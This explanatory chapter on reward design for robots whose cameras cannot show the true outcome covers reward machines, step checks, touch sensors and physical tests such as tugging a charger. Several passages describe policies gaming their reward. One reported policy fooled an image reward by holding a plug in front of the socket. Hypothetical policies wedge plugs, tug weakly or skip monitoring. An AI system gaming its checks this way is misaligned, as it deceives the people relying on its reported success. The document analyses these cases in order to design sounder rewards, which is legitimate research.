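Instead of leaving a network to work out what to remember, a designer can specify the memory. A reward machine is a finite automaton, a simple device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state when certain events occur. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, define it by four parts:

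- a finite set U of machine states
- a starting state u₀
- a rule δ_U(u, ℓ) that gives the next machine state after the events ℓ
- a rule δ_R(u, o, a) that gives the reward for observation o and action a in machine state u

The bread task needs only two machine states, "not yet cooked" and "cooked". The event "bread in the skillet" switches the machine from the first to the second. The reward for bread on the plate is 0 before the switch and 1 after it, even if the images are identical.

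A state machine that computes the right reward may still store too little history for the policy. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an agent has to fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The agent observes only which room it is in. Sitting on the sofa earns a reward only after a visit to the toilet, so a machine with two states is enough to predict every reward. But when the agent is in the corridor, neither its observation nor the machine's state shows whether it has the key and can enter the locked room. Wu and colleagues therefore learn a second automaton, a transition machine, that stores the history needed to predict the next observation. The policy receives the states of both machines along with the current observation.

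In this framework, a labelling function still has to detect the events from the observations. A machine for the charger would need an event such as "pins fully inserted", which the function couldn't detect from any image of the flush charger. Learning the machine from recorded attempts doesn't avoid this problem, because the method learns from the recorded rewards. If an aliased reward model produced those rewards, the machine will reproduce its mistakes.

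*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses a general vision-language model to detect the events. One model splits a task into numbered steps and writes a reward function for each. During training, a second model receives an image from the start of the attempt and a current one, and judges whether the current step is complete. If it is, the program gives a one-time bonus, increases the step number by one and switches to the next reward function.

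They tested the two parts of this design separately, on tasks from three simulated benchmarks. The table gives average success rates.

| Reward | Policy training uses the step number | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Current step's reward only | 67.8% | 46.9% |
| All steps' rewards at once | 42.8% | 40.2% |

Step-by-step rewards worked much better when the networks that learned from them also received the step number. Without it, step-by-step rewards scored 46.4% on the Meta-World benchmark, compared with 53.0% for rewarding all steps at once. A reward that depends on a remembered step creates new aliasing for a policy without that memory, because the same observation earns different rewards at different steps.

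A further test withheld the step number from the policy and varied whether the critic, a second network that predicts future reward during training, received it. The policy succeeded in 67.2% of attempts when the critic had the number and 58.7% when it didn't. The first figure varied by 10.8 points between training runs, more than the 8.5-point difference, so this is weak evidence. A policy that worked from image features instead of exact object positions succeeded in 37.2% of attempts with the step number and 37.1% without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this policy's main problem was recognising where things were. In four other tasks, however, giving the step number to an image-based policy raised its success on a real robot from 16.7% to 25.0%.

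Across 75 simulated tasks, RoboStep averaged 49.0%, compared with 4.4% for policies trained on Robometer's progress scores and 11.8% for SOLE-R1, the best of the visual progress models. The comparison favours RoboStep because its reward functions for individual steps use state information from the simulator, such as object positions, while the visual models had to work from images.

### One wrong entry in the memory

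When a reward depends on remembered progress, a mistake lasts longer than one about a single image. Zhang and colleagues added errors to RoboStep's completion checks on Meta-World tasks. Policies succeeded 94.0% of the time with no errors, 66.0% when the check wrongly rejected 30% of completed steps, and 21.8% when it wrongly accepted 30% of incomplete steps. After a wrong rejection, the program can check again later, but a wrong acceptance gives the bonus and moves both the reward and the policy on to the next step.

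Frequent checks make this worse. If each check has an independent 5% chance of accepting an incomplete step, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in 20 checks is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

This may be why the success rate on Meta-World rose from 12.7% with checks every 16 time steps to 31.4% with checks every 128. Under exact aliasing, less frequent checking won't help, because the errors aren't independent.

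### Reversals and recoveries

Memory can also preserve credit for something the robot has since undone, as some models did with the fallen bookshelf in RRM-Bench-1K. In RoboStep's basic form, the step number can only rise. Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences by undoing a completed step in four tasks during evaluation. The policies had not been trained to recover. With the step number frozen, they recovered in 1.5% of attempts. When a vision-language model compared the current image with an earlier one and corrected the number, they recovered in 76.0%, almost the same as the 76.5% with the true step number. These reversals were visible. If a charger slipped loose behind its own body, the images would not show the change, so the model could not detect that the step number was wrong.

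If the step number can fall during training and the robot gets the bonus every time it completes a step, it can collect more reward by repeatedly dropping an object and picking it up. The designer has to subtract the bonus when the robot undoes the step. Potential-based shaping does this automatically, because a fall in the score removes the reward that the earlier rise added, apart from discounting.

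The recurrent model from Wang and colleagues learns about setbacks from real recordings in which people have marked the frames where something went wrong. Before a mistake, the progress label rises at some rate α per frame. If the mistake lasts L frames and begins at progress v, the label falls during the mistake by

β = min(α, v/L)

per frame, and then rises again towards the end of the stage. The v/L keeps the label from falling below zero. Suppose progress is 0.4 and has been rising by 0.002 per frame when the robot makes a mistake that lasts 50 frames. The label falls by 0.1, to 0.3.

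These labels are a rough proxy for true progress, because they fall according to how long a mistake lasts, not how much progress the robot loses. Closing the gripper on empty air for 50 frames lowers the label as much as dropping a bottle for 50 frames, although the first may undo no progress.

Wang and colleagues compared their recurrent model with SARM, an earlier model that estimates the stage of a task and the progress within it, after training both on the same labels. On the bottle task, the recurrent model had a slightly lower average error, 0.033 against 0.035, but SARM ordered the moments of an attempt better, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. A designer might prefer the recurrent model for estimating the amount of progress, and SARM if only the order of moments matters. Wang and colleagues haven't yet used their model to train a policy.

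### When the answer is in the history but the network doesn't learn it

Suppose a robot presses a button that switches a hidden pump on or off, and the pump starts off. The pump is running if the number of presses so far is odd. The recording contains enough information to determine the pump's state, but a network can use it only if it keeps count of the presses.

*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a network to keep such a count. Each task was a small automaton with a hidden state. At every step, either the agent or chance picked a symbol, which changed the state. The agent observed every symbol but never the state, and earned a reward of 1 if the final state was an accepted one. When trained directly on the correct states, the same kind of recurrent network tracked the hidden state perfectly on the main test tasks, even in sequences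 four times longer than those in training.

An agent that learned only from the final reward often failed to track the hidden state. Allchin generated 153 new automata, trained five agents on each, and used a simple classifier, called a probe, to try to read the hidden state from each agent's internal activity. The hardest automata were those in which no symbol leads two different states to the same next state. The pump is one of these, because each press switches it from on to off or from off to on. An ordinary two-position switch isn't, because moving it to "on" gives the same result wherever it was before, so the agent can forget everything earlier. The probe failed to recover the state for 86 of the 103 automata of the pump's kind, and for 20 of the 50 others.

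An agent could in principle earn a high reward without learning the state, but this was rare. Agents reached 85% of the best achievable reward in only 2 of the 106 failures, and the median was 48%, so a low reward usually exposed the failure. However, the environment computed the true reward from the hidden state. If the reward came instead from a reward model that had also failed to track the state, a high score would no longer be evidence that the policy had tracked it.

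Allchin suggests that chance events erase the connection between early actions and the final reward. In a task like the pump's, a single later random symbol makes both final states equally likely, so the outcome carries no information about an earlier choice unless the agent reacts to what happened in between. If the agent controls half the steps and its later actions ignore these events, the bound on the learning signal from an action halves with every later step, falling to about a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. Allchin presents this as a possible mechanism, and trained agents may not satisfy its assumptions.

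The results suggest that a reward model with memory may need labels for intermediate steps as well as the final outcome, although Allchin tested policies, not reward models. More informative observations also helped. In a task that required counting in cycles of five, agents reached about half of the best achievable reward, but they reached 90% when an extra signal revealed the hidden state in one step out of ten.

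## Adding sensors and physical tests

Allchin's agents did much better when an extra signal revealed the hidden state in one step out of ten. The phone charger task also needs such a signal, because neither the last image nor the whole recording shows where the charger's pins are. The signal could come from another sensor or from a physical test, such as having the robot tug the charger.

### How a further signal splits aliased states

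A sensor partitions the possible states into non-overlapping groups, where all the states in a group produce the same reading. *Visibility-Inspired Models of Touch Sensors for Navigation* (2022) treats two sensors as equivalent if they produce the same partition, even if their readings differ.

Suppose the charger can end up seated, stopped short or visibly missing the outlet. A camera partitions these states into {seated, stopped short} and {missed}. A wire that carries current when the pins make contact partitions them into {seated} and {stopped short, missed}. A robot with both signals confuses two states only if both sensors group them together, so its groups are the overlaps between the camera's groups and the wire's. Here each state ends up in its own group. *On the Structure of Information* (2024) calls the result the coarsest common refinement of the two partitions. Harmful aliasing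 disappears once every group contains only states with the same true reward.

The wire provides one bit, while a second camera might provide a million pixels per frame. Extra cameras improved the scores of most models that Liang and colleagues tested with them. But if every camera faces the charger's plastic body, the images still don't distinguish "seated" from "stopped short".

If readings are noisy, we can measure the benefit of another signal as we did the benefit of history, by how much it reduces the smallest possible average squared error. When 90% of the flush-looking chargers are seated, that error is 0.09 with the camera alone. Adding a second camera with the same blind spot leaves it at 0.09, while adding a perfect contact wire reduces it to zero. Adding a force check that reads "seated" for 95% of the seated chargers and 5% of the unseated ones reduces it to about 0.036.

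Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?*, compared versions of one touch signal on a real robot. A camera inside the fingertip films a soft pad with markers in it. The researchers trained policies on the raw images, on maps of the pad's depth and surface angles, or on "marker flow", which records how far the markers shift sideways. Every policy also received images from two ordinary cameras. The table gives successes out of 30 for each task.

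| Touch input | Reorient and insert tube | Wipe board | Insert peg | Total of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 18 | 20 | 52 |
| Raw touch images | 22 | 24 | 20 | 66 |
| Depth and surface angles | 20 | 19 | 21 | 60 |
| Marker flow | 22 | 23 | 22 | 67 |
| All three | 23 | 25 | 23 | 71 |

The raw touch images didn't improve peg insertion, but they helped with the other two tasks. Marker flow did as well as the raw images overall, even though it is computed from them and can't contain any information they lack. Differences of a few trials could easily be chance, and the touch data served as policy input, not as a reward. Still, the benefit of touch clearly varied more with the task than with how much of the touch image the policy received.

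### Measuring the outcome directly

Some plugs can be wired to detect electrical contact. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) trained a real robot arm to insert a USB plug, with a reward of 1 when the electrical connection was live and 0 otherwise. They could detect the connection automatically only for USB. They also trained the arm on USB and two harder connectors, D-Sub and Model-E, with a reward based on how closely the pixels of a 32 by 32 greyscale image matched those of a picture of the finished insertion.

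Some policies learned from scratch, while others learned corrections to a simple built-in controller that steered the gripper towards coordinates the researchers supplied. The table shows success rates over 25 attempts for one learning algorithm, soft actor-critic. The first figure in each cell is for exact goal coordinates and the second for coordinates with errors of up to a millimetre.

| Reward and method | USB | D-Sub | Model-E |
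|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone, no learning | 100%, 60% | 100%, 44% | 52%, 24% |
| Image distance, from scratch | 36%, 32% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Image distance, with controller | 100%, 80% | 100%, 64% | 100%, 76% |
| Electrical signal, from scratch | 16%, 8% | not tested | not tested |
| Electrical signal, with controller | 88%, 84% | not tested | not tested |

With the controller, the two rewards did about equally well on USB, differing by three attempts with exact coordinates and one without. The comparison is also imperfect because the policies trained on the electrical signal received the gripper's position and the vertical force, while those trained on image distance received only the image. The choice of algorithm mattered more. With a second algorithm, TD3, the electrical signal gave 100% and 36% with the controller, and image distance gave 0%.

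The good image-based results depended on the controller. Without it, the policy sometimes learned to "hack" the reward by moving the plug down in front of the socket or behind it. Distance from the camera is hard to judge in an image from one angle, so a plug in front of the socket can look much like one inside it. The controller prevented this by holding the plug above the socket, which kept the policy away from states that looked like success in the image but didn't make the image more informative.

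The electrical signal has no such weakness when the task is only to make a connection, and Schoettler and colleagues describe it as the exact true reward. It could still be wrong for a slightly different task. If the task also requires a memory module's clips to engage, a working connection may not show whether they have. If a charger needs power from the outlet to produce the signal, it will fail the test in an outlet without power even when it is fully seated.

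An instrument can also make the outcome visible to an ordinary camera. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (2026) includes a board with car-wiring connectors, some of them partly hidden. Its two-pin connectors have small lights that come on when the electrical connection succeeds. A reward model could detect such a light in an image, as long as the gripper wasn't covering it.

### Instruments used only in training

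Few tasks have an electrical signal, so researchers have added other instruments to the training set-up. Lin and colleagues list several from earlier work. Some experimenters put the objects on scales or attached motion-capture markers to them. Others attached a motion sensor to a door handle to measure how far the handle had turned and whether the door had opened. In another experiment, a second robot arm held the object, so the position of that arm's gripper gave the object's position.

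With an instrument like this, the charger robot could learn to insert the charger even if its own camera never showed the pins, but it couldn't detect whether a particular attempt had succeeded.

Removing the instruments after training doesn't change the policy, but the robot no longer receives a reward. Lin and colleagues point out that most robots trained this way can't keep learning after deployment. They add that instruments take time and money to set up, and that some materials are especially difficult to instrument. To measure the full state of a rope or a cloth, an engineer would have to instrument every part of it, and attaching sensors to food would be even harder.

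A camera-only reward model trained on the instrument's readings can't replace the instrument, because the two kinds of flush-looking charger still produce the same image and so get the same score.

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses a framework that separates the reward from the means of observing it. The environment always produces a reward, but a "monitor" may withhold it, and the agent then receives a symbol for "unobservable" instead of a number. For example, if a supervisor who has been giving rewards leaves the room, the agent stops receiving them, but the task does not change.

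### A reward learned from touch

A touch sensor in the robot's fingers can stay in place after training. In *TaRL*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on touch alone. They used the design of ReWiND, the video model that scores progress from all frames up to the present, but replaced the video with readings from a sensor on each of the gripper's two fingers. Each reading maps how far every point on the sensor's soft surface has moved in three dimensions. The model receives readings from 16 moments spread over the attempt so far and outputs a progress score between 0 and 1.

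Its training labels depend on the kind of recording:

- **Successful attempts:** step t of an attempt with T steps gets the label t/T.
- **Rewound attempts:** a successful recording that plays forward to step i and then t steps backwards, as in ReWiND, gets the label (i − t)/T. With T = 100 and i = 60, the label falls to 0.4 after 20 backward steps.
- **Failed attempts:** every step gets the label 0.

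The last rule lowers scores early in an attempt. A robot that drops a nut at the end may have gripped it well at the start, and its touch readings until the drop may match those of a success. If several original recordings match until the halfway point and half of them later fail, the ideal score at that point is 0.25 instead of 0.5, ignoring rewound recordings.

Wu and colleagues tested the model in simulation on placing a box, inserting a peg, assembling gears and threading a nut. Each task started with the object on the table, so the robot had to grasp it first. For each task, they trained a reward model on 200 successful and 800 failed attempts, all with the object in one position, and then trained policies with the object in other positions. The simulator supplied rewards for reaching, lifting, moving and placing the object, but none for a stable grasp or precise contact.

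Adding the touch score raised success on nut threading from 34% to 56%, and policies learned faster on most of the tasks. A simpler touch reward, which only registered whether the robot was holding the nut, worked less well because it stayed the same once the robot had a grip. Policies that already received the touch readings still learned faster with TaRL's touch reward.

On a real robot, the policies learned from a fixed set of 90 successful and 90 failed attempts per task. A person labelled whether each attempt had succeeded, and TaRL added its progress scores. Success rose from 37% to 97% at picking up a cube and by 45 percentage points at picking up a peg. The smallest gain was 10 points, for inserting the peg, where contact happens inside the hole.

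Wu and colleagues also compared touch with vision by training ReWiND on the same kinds of task. When the training data covered only one object position, ReWiND's visual score failed at new positions. Even with data from several positions, its average scores for successes and failures differed by only 0.1 at new positions, compared with 0.5 at familiar ones, while TaRL's touch scores for the two outcomes stayed well apart. In one successful gear assembly, the visual score rose quickly and levelled off when the gripper reached the gear, whereas the touch score kept rising until the gears were together. Using both scores sped up training, and success at peg insertion rose substantially.

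These experiments test touch as a guide for learning. The simulator or a person always decided whether the task had succeeded, so the experiments don't show how TaRL would score a peg that stopped just short of the bottom. The program adds a fixed fraction of TaRL's score, usually 0.175, to the reward at every step. Unlike the terms in potential-based shaping, these additions don't cancel, so a robot could keep earning reward by holding a position that the model wrongly scored highly.

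### What touch readings leave out

A touch sensor in the fingers also has aliases. A box held above the right shelf feels the same as one held above the wrong shelf. This is harmless for judging whether the grip is firm, and it helps explain why TaRL works at new object positions, but it would be harmful if TaRL had to judge where the box ended up. Similarly, Bedi's detector that used the final image caught most of the misplaced pegs missed by the one that used joint data.

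Force readings may not distinguish the edge of an opening from the surface beside it, because both can resist the plug equally firmly. Shan and colleagues therefore instructed their agent to slide the plug across the surface while keeping contact, and to move to the next stage only when both wrist cameras showed the plug's head filling the opening.

Processing the readings can create further aliases. TaRL divides all the touch maps in its input by the largest absolute value in any of them:

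n(x) = x / max|x|

If every value becomes c times as large, the largest one does too, and the factor cancels:

n(cx) = cx / (c × max|x|) = n(x)

Suppose a robot wipes a table with a force of 3 newtons in one attempt and 6 in another, and doubling the force doubles every movement of the sensor's surface. After scaling, the model receives exactly the same input for both attempts. If the task requires at least 5 newtons, as Shan and colleagues' strict standard for wiping did, these states are harmfully aliased even though the sensor recorded the difference. A real soft surface wouldn't move in exact proportion to the force, so small differences would probably remain and the aliasing would be near instead of exact. The model can still detect a change of force within an attempt, because scaling preserves the ratio between early and late readings.

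Wu and colleagues scale the readings so that the model learns patterns that carry over to other objects. A model trained on placing boxes also worked for placing cans. A designer who needed the absolute force could give the model the scaling factor as an extra input, though the model might then transfer less well to other objects.

Thresholds discard information too. In *OMNITACTUNE*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot with a reward that combined the object's visible motion with two touch signals. One signal added a fixed amount when the fingertip's average indentation passed a threshold. The other subtracted a large penalty and ended the attempt when the sensor's markers moved too far. Between these limits, a loose grip and a tight one earned the same touch reward.

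After 40 minutes of training, the method's success rate at inserting a charger into a power strip rose from 10% to 100% in tests of 20 attempts, compared with 30% for a baseline without touch. But a human operator still decided when an attempt had succeeded and assigned the final reward of 1. Yu and colleagues also warn that repeated contact wears out the hardware, especially fragile camera-based touch sensors.

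### Acting on the world to reveal the state

Some properties don't show up in any passive reading. *Interactive Perception* (2016), a survey, cites weight, roughness and softness as properties that a robot can learn about only through physical interaction. A test of this kind is an action after which look-alike states stop looking alike. Let s₁ be the seated charger and s₂ the one that stopped short, and let s₁′ and s₂′ be the states after a tug. The tug works as a test if

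O(s₁) = O(s₂) but O(s₁′) ≠ O(s₂′),

for example because the second charger comes out. No new sensor is necessary.

Robots that learn to grasp have relied on physical tests for years. In *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), the robot lifted each object 20 centimetres, and the gripper's force readings then determined whether the grasp counted as a success. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) describes two checks that fail in different cases. The first was whether the fingers had closed completely, which works for large objects but can miss thin ones. For the second, the robot tried to drop the object back into the bin, and a program compared images taken before and after the drop, with the arm out of view. If nothing changed, the gripper had probably been empty.

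*QT-Opt* (2018) used the image comparison alone to compute the reward. Its final policy grasped objects successfully 96% of the time. The researchers examined 28 recorded failures and found that 3 were successes the test had missed. The test can miss small objects because dropping one changes few pixels. These errors are false negatives, which Lin and colleagues found much less harmful than false positives.

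Even a good test needs a sensor that can register its result. In *Temporal Visuo-Tactile Learning for Dexterous Grasp Stability* (2026), a robot hand lifts an object by 100 millimetres and holds it for three seconds. The grasp counts as stable if a camera finds the object at least 50 millimetres higher than before. Sometimes the hand hides the object from the camera, so the program estimates the outcome from the positions of the fingertips. The researchers also checked the labels manually.

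The appropriate test depends on the task. In *Tactile-WAM* (2026), the robot turns a gear after assembly to verify that it engages with its neighbour. *High-speed electrical connector assembly by structured compliance in a finray-effect gripper* (2023) mentions that pushing, pulling and again pushing the cable could check a finished connection. A robot that puts a bottle opener in a drawer, out of its camera's view, could move the camera before closing the drawer or reopen the drawer afterwards.

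### What a test costs

Physical tests take time, wear out parts and can undo the success they are meant to confirm. *Active Visual Perception* (2025), a review of robots that choose their own views, recommends weighing the expected effect of a new view on the task against the resources needed to get it. The same comparison works for deciding whether to run a physical test, such as tugging on a part.

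Take the earlier costs of 10 for accepting a failed attempt and 1 for rejecting a successful one, with a 90% chance that the charger is seated. Without a test, the best choice is to reject, at an expected cost of 0.9. Now suppose a tug leaves 97% of seated chargers in place, but only 20% of those that stopped short. If the robot accepts the chargers that stay in, the expected cost is

0.1 × 0.2 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.03 × 1 = 0.227.

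The tug is therefore worth making if its total penalty, including the work of putting back any seated chargers it pulls out, is less than about 0.67. It would be worth nothing if it were so gentle that every charger stayed in place or so strong that every charger came out. The right force may be hard to choose in advance because the ContactBench outlets vary widely in tightness.

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, notes that a robot gathering information this way needs a calibrated rule for when to stop. If a charger stays in place after the first tug, the chance that it is seated is about 98%. A second tug would be worth at most 0.15, and probably less, because a half-inserted charger that resisted once is likely to resist again.

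### When the robot controls its own test

A robot can use tests to decide what to do next. If the charger feels loose, for example, the robot can push it again. *LEAF* (2026) gives robot agents written instructions that tell them to try a small reversible action and look at the result before taking one they can't easily undo. Before finishing, they are told to check each condition of the task against a fresh observation and "claim success only when you can point to evidence".

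Letting the robot run the test that determines its reward is riskier. Suppose the reward is 1 if the charger looks flush and stays in place after a tug. If the policy chooses the force, it can earn the full reward by resting the plug in the slots and barely pulling. A separate program that always tugs with the same force prevents this, but the policy may find another way to pass, such as wedging the plug in at an angle so that it resists the tug without making electrical contact. The table shows the average rewards if a wedged plug always looks flush and survives 90% of the fixed-force tugs, and a resting plug always falls out under them.

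| Strategy | Policy chooses the force | Separate program tugs | Tug and electrical check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful insertion | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Resting the plug | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wedging the plug | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the second column, the tug distinguishes the resting plug from the seated one, but the wedged plug still passes, so training would favour wedging. The electrical check also distinguishes the wedged plug from the seated one because it measures the outcome itself, not just resistance to pulling.

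A policy may also avoid tests altogether. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes an agent that can press a button to observe its rewards, but monitoring carries a penalty. The best policy leaves monitoring off and goes straight to the goal, because the agent receives the same reward there whether or not the reward is observed. This is sensible for an agent that already knows the way. But if the charger robot could skip the tug and earn the camera's score of 0.9 instead, it would do better to rest every plug and never test one. The training program therefore has to control when tests happen, either after every attempt or at random, as with the random checks on attempts that a reward model leaves unscored.

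Some outcomes can't be checked with any test the robot can perform. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an agent with three choices. One leads to a snake, one to gold bars, and one to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent can never observe the result of the third. The paper's method assumes the lowest possible value for rewards the agent can never observe, so the agent takes the gold. A charger robot that followed the same rule would avoid any outlet where it couldn't check the connection, even if its insertions there usually worked.
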